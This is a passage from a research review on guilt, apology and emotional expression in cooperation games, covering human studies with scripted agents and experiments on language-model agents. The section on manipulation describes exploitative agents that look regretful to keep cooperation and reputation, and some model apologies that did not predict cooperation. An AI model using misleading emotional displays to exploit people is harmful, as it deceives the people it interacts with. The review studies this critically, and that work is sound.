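Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more game points than moral ones, so most of the moral types would be at a disadvantage if agents could copy the reward functions of higher scorers. Hughes and colleagues had left open whether aversion to inequality would emerge if the rewards evolved. In both studies, as in the 1997 simulation, the researchers fixed the sentiments in advance, so the results do not explain why an agent would have them.

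### Training language models with moral rewards

The same rewards can train a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) by having it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and giving it deontological or utilitarian rewards for its moves. A model that had already learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it this way. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other games defined by a payoff table.

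Companies more often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Tennant and colleagues object that this leaves the values implicit, whereas a reward function makes them explicit. This advantage may be limited, because the deontological agents of 2024 had an explicit reward function and still behaved in ways that surprised their designers.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a related method, with example answers instead of rewards. The researchers calculated what a self-interested player and a partly moral one would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the results. Their moral player weighs its own payoff against what it would get if everyone acted as it does, the Kantian idea discussed earlier. A number κ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. In the standard game,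 where both players move at once, the moral player cooperates with anyone if κ is above one half.

Training on small games is more useful in practice if it also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Pedagogical Games*, a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which a whole group benefits from what each member contributes, and when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect, which is a concern for a field that has relied heavily on the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

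### Taking the size of guilt from people

Researchers have usually set the size of a moral reward by hand or searched for one that works. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure it in people. They used published data on 40 participants who had chosen between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely results. Sometimes participants chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few choices, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

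Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in a participant's happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They estimated this drop at 1.118 points and used it as a penalty weight for two learning agents that took turns choosing for both. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner did worse than the lottery's average, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall.

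Suppose that a lottery pays 15 points more or less than its average, which is typical of those in the experiment. The partner falls 15 points short half the time, so the expected guilt is about 8.4 points. An agent that has learned this takes the lottery only if it pays at least that much more than the safe option on average. With a weight of 1 the threshold would be 7.5. Mehta and Shah compared four weights:

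| Weight on guilt | Share of safe choices | Reported welfare | Guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 | | |

The agents with the measured weight came closest to the human participants, but the measurement is very imprecise. Its standard error is 7.39, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −13 to 16, and the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). All four weights in the table lie well inside that interval. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the number as a starting assumption. They also trained each version only once, with the same random seed, so some of the difference between the agents with weights of 1 and 1.118 could be chance.

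Even a better estimate would leave a problem with units. The 1.118 is a change on a happiness scale for each bad outcome, but the agents' reward multiplies it by lottery points. Nothing in the data shows that a point of happiness is worth a point of payoff. Participants may also have chosen the safe option because they disliked risk to themselves, a motive the agents' reward leaves out. A weight that matches how often people chose the safe option could therefore reflect dislike of risk as well as guilt.

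Reported welfare was lowest with the measured weight, at 18.4 compared with 22.7 without guilt. These figures probably include the guilt penalty. Mehta and Shah calculate welfare from the agents' returns, and they say it was highest without guilt because nothing penalised risky choices. If the penalty is in the same units as welfare, adding it back gives 21.3 with the measured weight, still below 22.7. The same calculation gives 23.2 for a weight of 1, so either the units differ or a single training run is too noisy to rank the conditions reliably.

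The design of the task gives a firmer reason to expect guilt to lower points. Both players face the same lottery, so a choice that raises the decider's average payoff raises the partner's by the same amount. A selfish agent that learns well therefore already does what is best for both on average, and there is no social dilemma. Guilt can only make the agent turn down lotteries that would have benefited them both. It may make the agents more like people, who often prefer a safe result for a partner to a slightly better gamble, but it does not make them cooperate more or earn more points.

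## Experiments with people facing agents that show emotion

In these experiments, people play a game with a scripted agent, whereas programmers wrote the rules for both sides in the simulations described so far. Researchers can therefore test whether people treat the agent differently when it shows gratitude or remorse. They usually keep the agent's strategy the same and change only its facial expressions.

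### The same strategy with a different face

*Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents* (de Melo, Zheng and Gratch, 2009) reports an experiment in which 28 people played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of two animated human characters on a screen. The payoffs were imaginary prison sentences. Both characters moved at random for the first five rounds, to make their strategy harder to guess, and then played tit-for-tat. One kept a neutral face, while the other looked grateful after mutual cooperation and remorseful, with blushing cheeks, after exploiting the player. When the player exploited it, the second character looked angry if they had both cooperated in the previous two rounds, and otherwise reproachful or sad.

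On average, people cooperated in 16.6 rounds with the expressive character and 12.9 with the neutral one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but with so few people the true gap could be from about 1 to 6.5 rounds. Players also rated the expressive character as more human-like, at 4.4 on a six-point scale compared with 3.3 for the neutral one. They did not rate it as significantly more considerate of their welfare, so de Melo and colleagues suggest that the faces may have influenced them unconsciously.

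Another possible explanation is that the faces revealed the characters' strategy. Once the characters were playing tit-for-tat, a grateful or remorseful look always came before cooperation, and an angry or reproachful one before defection. A player who noticed this would have learned sooner that cooperating was worthwhile. Tit-for-tat would then have enlarged the effect, because a player who cooperates more often receives more cooperation in return. Also, since the other character's face hardly moved, any lively expression might have increased cooperation.

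### What the agent smiles at

Later experiments compared agents that were both expressive but reacted differently to the same outcomes. de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *A Computer Model of the Interpersonal Effect of Emotion*, bring several of these together. In one, 51 people played 25 rounds with each of two agents, whose strategy was again based on tit-for-tat:

| Outcome | "Cooperative" agent's face | "Individualistic" agent's face |
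|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | joy | neutral |
| Agent exploits the player | shame | joy |
| Player exploits the agent | anger | sadness |
| Both defect | sadness | sadness |

People cooperated significantly more with the first agent. In a variant with 39 people, each agent smiled after one outcome and looked sad after the other three, so the two agents differed only in which outcome they smiled at. People again cooperated more with the agent that smiled at mutual cooperation, though de Melo and colleagues describe this only as a tendency.

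The order of play also mattered. In the experiment with 51 people, the effect came mainly from those who had played with the individualistic agent before the cooperative one. People also cooperated more with an agent that showed cooperative expressions than with one that showed none, again mainly when they had met the expressionless agent first. They did not cooperate less with an agent that showed selfish expressions than with an expressionless one.

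Pooling more than 12,000 rounds from these experiments gave the following chances that a player would cooperate in the next round:

| Outcome | Agent's face | Player cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | joy | 72% |
| | neutral | 62% |
| | sadness | 61% |
| Agent exploited the player | shame | 36% |
| | sadness | 34% |
| | neutral | 26% |
| | joy | 26% |

A look of shame therefore kept some exploited players cooperating, but most still defected. When the researchers predicted individual moves that they had kept out of the fitting, knowing the face as well as the outcome reduced errors only from 38.2 to 38.0 per cent. The face helped much more with averages, where a model that used it reproduced 17 of 21 comparisons from the original experiments and one that used only the outcome reproduced 9. This is a fairly easy test, since the researchers had fitted both models to data from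 those experiments.

### Working backwards from a smile

De Melo's group explains these results by what it calls reverse appraisal. If emotions depend on how events affect a person's goals, as appraisal theory holds, then someone who knows what happened and sees the person's emotion can infer those goals.

If an agent smiles after it and a person have both cooperated, the person can infer that the agent likes this outcome and will probably try to repeat it. The same smile after the agent exploits the person suggests that it likes winning at their expense and will probably defect again.

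In *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues asked 405 people to imagine the first round of a five-round game. Each person learned of one outcome and watched videos of agents reacting to it with different expressions. They then judged how each agent viewed the outcome and how likely it was to cooperate next. In a second study, 202 people read statements instead of seeing faces, such as "I do NOT like this outcome and I blame YOU for it". The statements affected expectations of cooperation in much the same way as the matching faces, which suggests that people responded to the agent's appraisal of the outcome and not to the face itself.

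The researchers turned this into a Bayesian model, which calculates the probability that a person will expect cooperation. It uses four yes-or-no judgements about the agent: whether it is pleased with the outcome, blames itself, blames the player, and feels able to deal with the result. These can combine in sixteen ways. If a stands for one combination, then:

P(expects cooperation | face, outcome) = Σ P(a | face) · P(expects cooperation | a, outcome)

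In the model, an observer who sees a joyful face has a 97 per cent chance of thinking the agent is pleased, a 21 per cent chance of thinking it blames itself, an 18 per cent chance of thinking it blames the player and a 91 per cent chance of thinking it feels able to cope. The observer is therefore most likely to think that the agent is pleased, blames nobody and feels able to cope, with a probability of about 0.97 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.91, or 57 per cent. An observer who thinks this expects cooperation with a probability of 64 per cent if the agent and the player have just cooperated, but only 24 per cent if the agent has just exploited the player.

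Adding up all sixteen combinations gives about 63 and 22 per cent. A simpler version, which learns from faces and outcomes without appraisals, gives 72 and 18 per cent. It also gives 67 per cent for an agent that looks guilty after exploiting the player and 25 per cent for one with a neutral face.

Including the face improved the model's accuracy from 62 to 70 per cent, but adding the appraisals did not improve it further. The appraisals did help when people read statements instead of seeing faces, raising accuracy from 57 to 67 per cent. In a third test, the researchers trained the models without any examples of joy after exploitation. The model with appraisals then predicted people's expectations correctly in 82 per cent of those cases, but so did the model that ignored faces, because both always predicted that people would expect defection.

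All these percentages measure how well the models predict people's expectations. They do not show that those expectations were correct, because the agents in the videos never made another move.

### Generous and extortionist partners

Tit-for-tat is a fairly cooperative strategy, so these experiments leave open whether a friendly face can help a more selfish strategy. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) tested this with two strategies that respond differently to cooperation. Players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. Players could also win money in a lottery.

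The generous agent always cooperated after the player had cooperated, and sometimes did so after the player had defected. The extortionist never cooperated after the player had defected. It cooperated 69 per cent of the time after both had cooperated, and 54 per cent of the time after it had defected while the player cooperated. By these figures, a player who always cooperates with the extortionist averages about 3.9 points a round, more than they would get from mutual defection, while the extortionist averages about 5.7.

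The agents' facial expressions changed how much people cooperated with the generous agent, but not with the extortionist. This somewhat eases the worry that exploitative agents could use displays of emotion to win cooperation.

People's feelings were easier to influence. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022) re-examined data from 319 participants in that experiment, who had believed they were playing with another person online. After each of the 20 rounds, participants had reported how they felt about the outcome before seeing their partner's reaction. This gave 6,380 reports.

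Participants took more pleasure in mutual cooperation when the partner habitually smiled at it, and more pleasure in exploiting the partner when it smiled after exploiting them. The partner's pattern of expressions affected these feelings more than whether it played generously or extortionately. In three of the four conditions, participants almost never reported joy in the round after the partner smiled, so they were not simply catching the emotion it showed.

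But the feelings participants reported were only weakly related to what they did next. The outcome of the round predicted their next move better than whether they had felt joy. This is some evidence against theories in which emotions drive cooperation, including those that add guilt or sympathy to a player's payoff. It is not decisive, because participants knew their partner would see the feelings they reported and may have chosen them to make an impression. Participants' own choices also helped determine the outcomes they reacted to, so comparisons between rounds cannot establish causation. And each participant supplied 20 reports, which are not independent, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

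### How emotion affects a reputation

Facial expressions that influence what people think of a partner may also influence how later partners treat it. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) had 711 people play 20 rounds with an agent that was either generous or extortionate. Participants were told that a questionnaire had shown the agent to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. The agent showed cooperative emotions, competitive emotions or none. When showing competitive emotions, it looked regretful after mutual cooperation, as if it had missed a chance to exploit the player.

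All three factors affected cooperation, but strategy had a much larger effect (partial eta squared of 0.183) than reputation (0.016) or emotion (0.015). People cooperated more with agents that showed cooperative emotions than with agents that showed competitive emotions or none. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* later used the same design with language models in place of the human players.

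At the end, participants rated how cooperative the agent was. Extortionists that started with a good reputation kept it if they showed cooperative emotions. Agents that started with a bad reputation could not recover just by playing generously, but could if they also showed cooperative emotions. De Melo and colleagues see this as a possible way of correcting mistakes, since a decent person may defect by accident or get a bad reputation unfairly. But the first result means an exploiter can protect its reputation by looking sorry.

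### Robots and weaker results

People may respond differently to a machine in the same room. *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face* (2017) reports an experiment in which people played the ultimatum game with a robot. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People offered the robot more when its crudely drawn face expressed emotion.

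Hsieh and Cross (2022), in *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots*, had 60 people play the prisoner's dilemma with a small robot that showed no emotion, and then with an angry robot and a sad one. The researchers expected cooperative people to help the sad robot and competitive people to take advantage of it, and they expected the reverse for the angry robot, but neither prediction held. How much people cooperated with the angry and sad robots depended on how much they had cooperated at the start.

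This was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data, so a negative result was as publishable as a positive one. But it did not test smiles or remorse, so it does not directly contradict the earlier findings. Hsieh and Cross describe a closer comparison, in which a humanoid robot showed joy after mutual cooperation and shame after exploiting the player. Participants found it friendlier than a robot without expressions but did not cooperate with it more. With only 14 participants, that experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

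*The Emotional Dilemma* (2023) reviews research showing that people tend to act more selfishly and less emotionally towards artificial agents than towards other people, although one study of a game with several players found more cooperation with robots. Results from participants who thought they were playing with a person may therefore overstate how well the same facial expressions would work for an agent known to be artificial.

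### Feelings that people really have

The agents in these experiments had no feelings, but other studies have tested whether real guilt makes people more cooperative. In *The effects of feelings of guilt on the behaviour of uncooperative individuals* (2003), Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au made some players feel guilty by having them write about a past experience. Those who had been uncooperative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma then cooperated more.

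In their second experiment, people played the ultimatum game twice, a week apart. Of those who felt guilty after making a selfish offer, about nine in ten made a generous one the next time, compared with about two in ten of those who felt no guilt. The researchers did not induce guilt in this experiment, so the people who felt it may already have been more inclined to be fair. De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2007), in *Moral sentiments and cooperation*, also found that inducing guilt made selfishly inclined people more cooperative, but inducing shame did not.

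Frank's theory requires that people can tell who is honest. *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) tested this by having strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, in private, and predicted what each would do. About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Players predicted to cooperate did so 81 per cent of the time, and those predicted to defect did so 57 per cent of the time, compared with an overall defection rate of 26 per cent.

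Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three further studies, combined the known replications, and confirmed that people predict such choices better than chance, even though the other person has a reason to deceive them. But people can learn much more from half an hour of conversation than from a face, so these studies do not show that they recognized defectors by blushes or other involuntary signs.

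*Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* describes a laboratory experiment that isolates the effect of facial expressions more closely. Each player saw an avatar that copied the other player's live expressions. People cooperated more than when they saw no face, particularly after a defection. The expressions came from real people, who may have felt the emotions they showed or faked them.

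### Is it manipulation?

The 2009 experiment only partly supports Frank's theory. De Melo and colleagues cite his view that people look for signs that a partner is willing to cooperate, and their participants did respond to such signs. But the character blushed only because it was programmed to. Emotional expressions can therefore help people coordinate with an artificial agent without guaranteeing that the agent is honest.

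Some critics argue that machines should not display emotions because a machine has no feelings, so any expression of them is a deception. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues reply that human expressions do not always reflect real feelings either. A person or machine can express regret to signal a sincere intention to repair a relationship, even without feeling regret. They think that ethicists should ask what an expression is for, and that a ban would remove a useful means of coordination.

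This reply is persuasive when an agent's behaviour matches its expression. The remorseful character from 2009 felt nothing, but once it was playing tit-for-tat it always cooperated in the round after it looked remorseful, so no one lost by trusting that look. The extortionist with cooperative faces, by contrast, looked regretful after exploiting a player who had cooperated, yet had a 46 per cent chance of exploiting that player again in the next round if they cooperated again. That expression is misleading about what the machine will do, whether or not it feels regret.

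Angelika-Nikita and colleagues acknowledge that agents could use emotional displays to manipulate people against their interests. Participants in the 2020 experiment partly resisted this, since an extortionist's friendly face did not make them cooperate more. The reputation experiment suggests a risk to others, because an extortionist that began with a good reputation could keep it by showing the right emotions. The people most at risk may be its next partners, who would know its reputation but would not have played with it.

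## Experiments with language-model agents

Programmers wrote the altruists' generosity into the 1997 simulation, and researchers gave many learning agents a penalty for guilt or envy, but nobody writes such a rule into a language model. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people and much of it about betrayal, remorse and returned favours. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model can predict such text better if it represents what the people in it feel. For example, a character who has cheated a friend will say different things depending on whether he is ashamed. The developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and it may use what it has learned about people in that role even if nobody intended it to.

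Researchers therefore have to find out whether a model contains anything that works like a moral sentiment, and whether it affects cooperation. They have shown models signs of emotion in a partner, tried to induce emotions in the models, and searched for emotion concepts inside one model.

The results of the experiments below date quickly because two model versions from the same company can behave quite differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released successors to all of their models in these experiments, and Google has replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

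### A partner's face, shown to a model

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* repeats the human experiment on reputation described in the previous section, with language models as the players. The scripted partners again differed in strategy, reputation and facial expressions. After each of the 20 rounds, the model received an uncaptioned picture of its partner's face. For example, after exploiting the model, a partner with cooperative expressions looked regretful, while one with competitive expressions smiled.

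The researchers began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without reasoning at length first. Each model played 702 games, 39 for each combination of reputation, strategy and expression. The table gives average cooperation and partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the effects of the others have been set aside:

| Factor | Most cooperation | Least cooperation | Partial eta squared |
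|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 74.4% (generous) | about 20 to 26% (extortionate) | 0.555 |
| Reputation | 58.5% (cooperative) | 33.4% (competitive) | 0.184 |
| Expression | 54.6% (cooperative) | 43.6% (competitive) | 0.036 |

The paper gives a cooperation rate of 33.4 per cent for extortionate partners, the same as for partners with a competitive reputation, but this can't be right. The reputation averages imply that overall cooperation was at most about 50 per cent, so if generous partners received 74.4 per cent, extortionate ones received at most about 26. The two 33.4 per cent figures also have identical standard errors, so someone probably copied the wrong line. All these averages include the people from the original experiment as well as the three models.

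The effect of the partner's facial expressions varied between models. Partial eta squared for expression was 0.114 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-4o and 0.012 for Claude 3.5, compared with 0.015 for people. In the last round with a generous partner of unknown reputation, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 37 of 39 games if the partner had shown cooperative expressions, 30 if it had stayed neutral, and 16 if it had shown competitive ones. The comparison with people needs care because repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do, so the same difference in cooperation produces a larger partial eta squared for a model.

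In one game, an extortionist with a good reputation had looked regretful, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the partner's "likely regret" as one reason it would cooperate again. In 2020, this kind of misleading display had not made people cooperate more with an extortionist. The researchers acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

They also tried a "harmony game", in which a partner's face should make no difference because cooperating always earns more. Cooperating earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if it defects, while defecting earns 7 and 3. The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time and responded to reputation, strategy and expression. Some of their sensitivity to faces in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from a tendency to answer friendly signals with friendly moves, whatever the payoffs.

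### The same faces and newer models

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which reason before answering. Each played ten games per combination. The partner's strategy mattered even more than before, with 91.2 per cent cooperation towards generous partners and 17.7 per cent towards extortionists. Reputation still had an effect, but facial expressions had none overall (partial eta squared of 0.003). When the models were tested separately, only Gemini 3 responded to facial expressions, and the evidence for that is weak because it rests on a p-value of 0.039 in one of three tests.

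The newer models still recognised the faces. Before each round, every model rated how likely its partner was to cooperate, and expressions affected these ratings about as much in the newer models (0.102) as in the older ones (0.083). But the newer models gave this information less weight when they chose. After an extortionist exploited it and looked sorry, Claude 4.6 wrote that the expression suggested "genuine remorse" but that it had to retaliate anyway.

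Expressions seem to have mattered most when the model had little else to go on. The table shows how often Gemini 3 cooperated with generous partners in the last round, out of ten games:

| Partner's reputation | Cooperative expressions | Neutral face | Competitive expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Unknown | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Competitive | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Here a friendly expression helped the partner very little compared with a neutral one, but a competitive expression hurt it a lot unless it had a good reputation. With the same partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever expressions the partners showed. Over whole games, GPT-5.2 usually cooperated unconditionally with generous partners of unknown reputation. When these partners showed competitive expressions, grim trigger described its play better.

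The newer models differ from the older ones in size and training as well as reasoning, so reasoning may not explain why they are less easily swayed by displays of emotion. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every choice, a request they had left out of the main runs with the older models because it can alter behaviour. In the harmony game, the newer models cooperated every time, and with their reasoning set to a minimum they did so in all but one round. So at least part of the improvement does not depend on long deliberation.

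Six models with freely available weights gave less orderly results. Facial expressions had a significant effect only on Google's Gemma 4, mainly when the partner's reputation was unknown. The other models may not have been able to read them.

### Apologies between copies of a model

Language models apologise readily. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether they cooperate after apologising. The researchers paired two copies of the same model and told both how the previous round had supposedly gone, for instance that one had exploited the other. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and gave a reason. After reading each other's answers, both chose their next move.

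The game used penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, an agent that exploited its partner received 0 and the partner 10. Mutual cooperation gave each of them 2, and mutual defection gave each 6. These are the rates of cooperation after an agent had exploited its partner and apologised, with the partner's rate for Claude and Mistral limited to the same cases:

| Model | Apologiser cooperates next | Partner cooperates next |
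|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved much as a guilty agent would. They apologised almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise, and they cooperated after apologising. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated in 73 per cent of cases if it apologised and in 41 per cent if it did not.

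Mistral's apologies followed a different pattern. It apologised at least as often after being exploited as after exploiting its partner. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent of the time if it had not, so the lack of an apology was a better sign that it would cooperate.

The models' stated reasons were also a poor guide to whether cooperation would follow. After exploiting their partners, Claude and Mistral often said they were apologising to repair trust. In games with a record of the previous round, mutual cooperation followed in about 74 per cent of the cases where Claude gave this reason, compared with 23 per cent for Mistral.

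These are only associations, because the agents chose whether to apologise. The experimenters did control what each agent was told about earlier rounds. When told it had exploited its partner, Claude apologised in about 70 per cent of cases if both players had apologised the round before, but in only 23 per cent if it alone had apologised. This resembles social guilt in the evolutionary models, which an agent acts on only if its partner shows guilt too. But Claude was responding to a description of a game it had never played.

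Some apparent insincerity was probably confusion. The instructions called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and the models sometimes mixed them up. One Claude agent described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, then chose Option A. After mutual cooperation, another proposed that both choose Option A to reduce their penalties, although this would have increased them. An agent that misreads the payoffs may defect while trying to cooperate, so the results do not distinguish false promises from mistakes.

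### Paying for an apology

In the evolutionary theory of apology, fakers have less to gain if an apology lowers the apologiser's own payoff. Ufeoshi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which an apologising agent could take over part of its partner's penalty. After exploiting their partners in 30 games per model, the agents behaved as follows:

| Model | Games with a payment | Average payment | Apologiser cooperated after paying | Partner cooperated after payment |
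|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

The best evidence that payment helped comes from Gemini. It always cooperated after apologising for exploitation, whether it had paid or not. Its partner cooperated in all 8 games with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one. Gemini's average payment was 5 points, which splits the penalties of 0 and 10 equally, so the partner may have been responding to the restored equality as much as to the apology.

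The payments were not randomly assigned, so something else about those games could have influenced both agents. Comparing the two experiments avoids part of this problem, because the researchers decided when payment was possible. Exploited GPT-5.5 agents cooperated about two thirds of the time when apologies cost nothing, and in 58 of 60 games when payments were available. But the first figure also includes games with a record of earlier rounds, so the conditions were not identical.

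Claude showed the opposite pattern. Both agents cooperated in 3 of its 14 games with a payment and in 9 of the 16 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral paid every time and still almost never regained its partner's cooperation. Paying therefore did not guarantee good conduct from the apologiser or forgiveness from the other agent. The transfers changed the penalties that the agents saw, but no later score depended on them.

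### Telling a model what to feel, or changing its activations

The simplest way to induce an emotion in a language model is to tell it how it feels. Mozikov and colleagues (2024) used this method to study models in cooperation and bargaining games. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites that work among studies in which instructions such as "you are angry" changed models' behavior. But a model told that it is angry may simply be imitating the familiar behavior of an angry character.

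Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, instead altered the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They took people's written accounts of events that had caused anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. For each emotion, they compared a model's activations on accounts of that emotion with its activations on the other accounts, and extracted a direction that distinguished the two sets. They then added this direction to the activations while the model made decisions, a technique called steering.

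Their main table covers 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, many of them small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The models played seven kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Most of the situations came from matches of the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II or from invented workplace stories, so the models were less likely to recognise a textbook example.

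Lin and colleagues measured how often steering changed the models' decisions, and how far it shifted them in the direction that research on people predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, without step-by-step reasoning, steering changed between about 3 and 45 per cent of choices, depending on the model. The net shift in the predicted direction was at most 9 percentage points and was slightly negative in two models, so Lin and colleagues reasonably describe emotion as an unstable control knob.

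As a control, the researchers also steered the models in random directions, which moved decisions about as far as emotional steering did. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, for example, emotional steering shifted decisions by an average of 0.373 of the possible range across all games, and random steering by 0.369. Emotional steering produced slightly more movement in the human direction, 0.039 compared with 0.002. Most of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, with only a small part specific to emotion.

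It is also uncertain how well the method induced the intended emotions. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues steered one layer of a model at a time and asked it to report its feelings. At a strength of 1, which is within the range used in the main experiment, steering towards anger made anger the preferred answer at 20 of the 88 layers they tested, but steering towards fear, disgust, sadness or surprise did not make that emotion the preferred answer at any layer. The main experiment altered many layers at once, so its effect may have been stronger.

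When the models reasoned step by step, 18 of the 23 shifted further under emotional steering. The averages for random steering rose similarly, so longer reasoning may give any disturbance more chances to affect the result. These results are consistent with the finding that newer models gave little weight to a partner's face, because a model can ignore a picture it is shown but has no comparable way to ignore a change to its own activations.

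Anger, which can lead to punishment, was the closest of the six emotions to a moral sentiment. The six did not include guilt or gratitude. In the ultimatum game, a model could punish an unfair proposer by refusing the offer and losing its own share. Several models moved further in the human direction when responding to offers than in the other games, although this result averages over all six emotions. None of the games tested whether a model would pay to punish unfairness towards someone else.

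### Outrage at an unfair split

Liu, Dai and colleagues tested that kind of punishment without telling the models to be angry. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in the divider's favor by up to 20 to 10. The model, an outsider with 10 points of its own, could accept the division or spend 0 to 9 points, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every round involved new players, so the model had nothing to gain from deterring a divider.

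The study compared 1,017 people with the same number of simulated agents from each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). After seeing the division, people and models rated how pleasant and intense their emotion was, on scales from −100 to 100. They then made their choice and rated their emotion again.

The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models accepted an equal split but punished a split of 16 to 14, and more inequality made little further difference. They were also less sensitive to cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to pay more.

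If a model spends 9 points to punish a split of 16 to 14, the three players end with 15 points in total instead of 40. Frank's angry player benefits because others fear its temper, but here no later player would know about the punishment.

More pleasant reported emotions went with less punishment of unfair divisions. After controlling for cost, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, but only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the cost of punishing than the other two. As punishment became more expensive, the link between emotion and punishment grew stronger in these reasoning models and weaker in people.

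To test whether emotion affected the decision, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking for emotional ratings. People and models punished less. Asking for ratings roughly doubled the odds that people punished, and it raised the odds by more than that in every model except o3-mini.

This is good evidence that asking about emotion changes what a model does, but weaker evidence that an emotion caused the change. The request for a rating draws attention to feelings, and once the model has reported a very unpleasant one, that answer becomes part of the text it uses to produce its decision. To address a related problem in people, the researchers had another group solve simple arithmetic instead, which did not increase punishment. They did not run this control with the models, so any extra question might have affected them.

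Liu and colleagues also gave each simulated agent the profile of a real participant, including scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. Without these profiles, the agents behaved less like people, so some of the resemblance came from descriptions the experimenters supplied.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a model's emotions from its behaviour or its own reports. Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, looked for them in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed patterns that also occurred in emotionally neutral text. This gave a direction for each emotion, similar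 in kind to those that Lin and colleagues used.

The researchers checked that the emotion directions tracked the meaning of a text and not just its vocabulary. The direction for guilt made words such as "conscience" and "blamed" more likely. Messages that suggested an emotion without naming it also activated the expected direction, including one from a user who had gone to a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday. When the researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller in a message, from safe to dangerous, the activity along the emotion directions changed.

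To test whether the directions affected behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. They then added a direction to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. The direction for "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the one for "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

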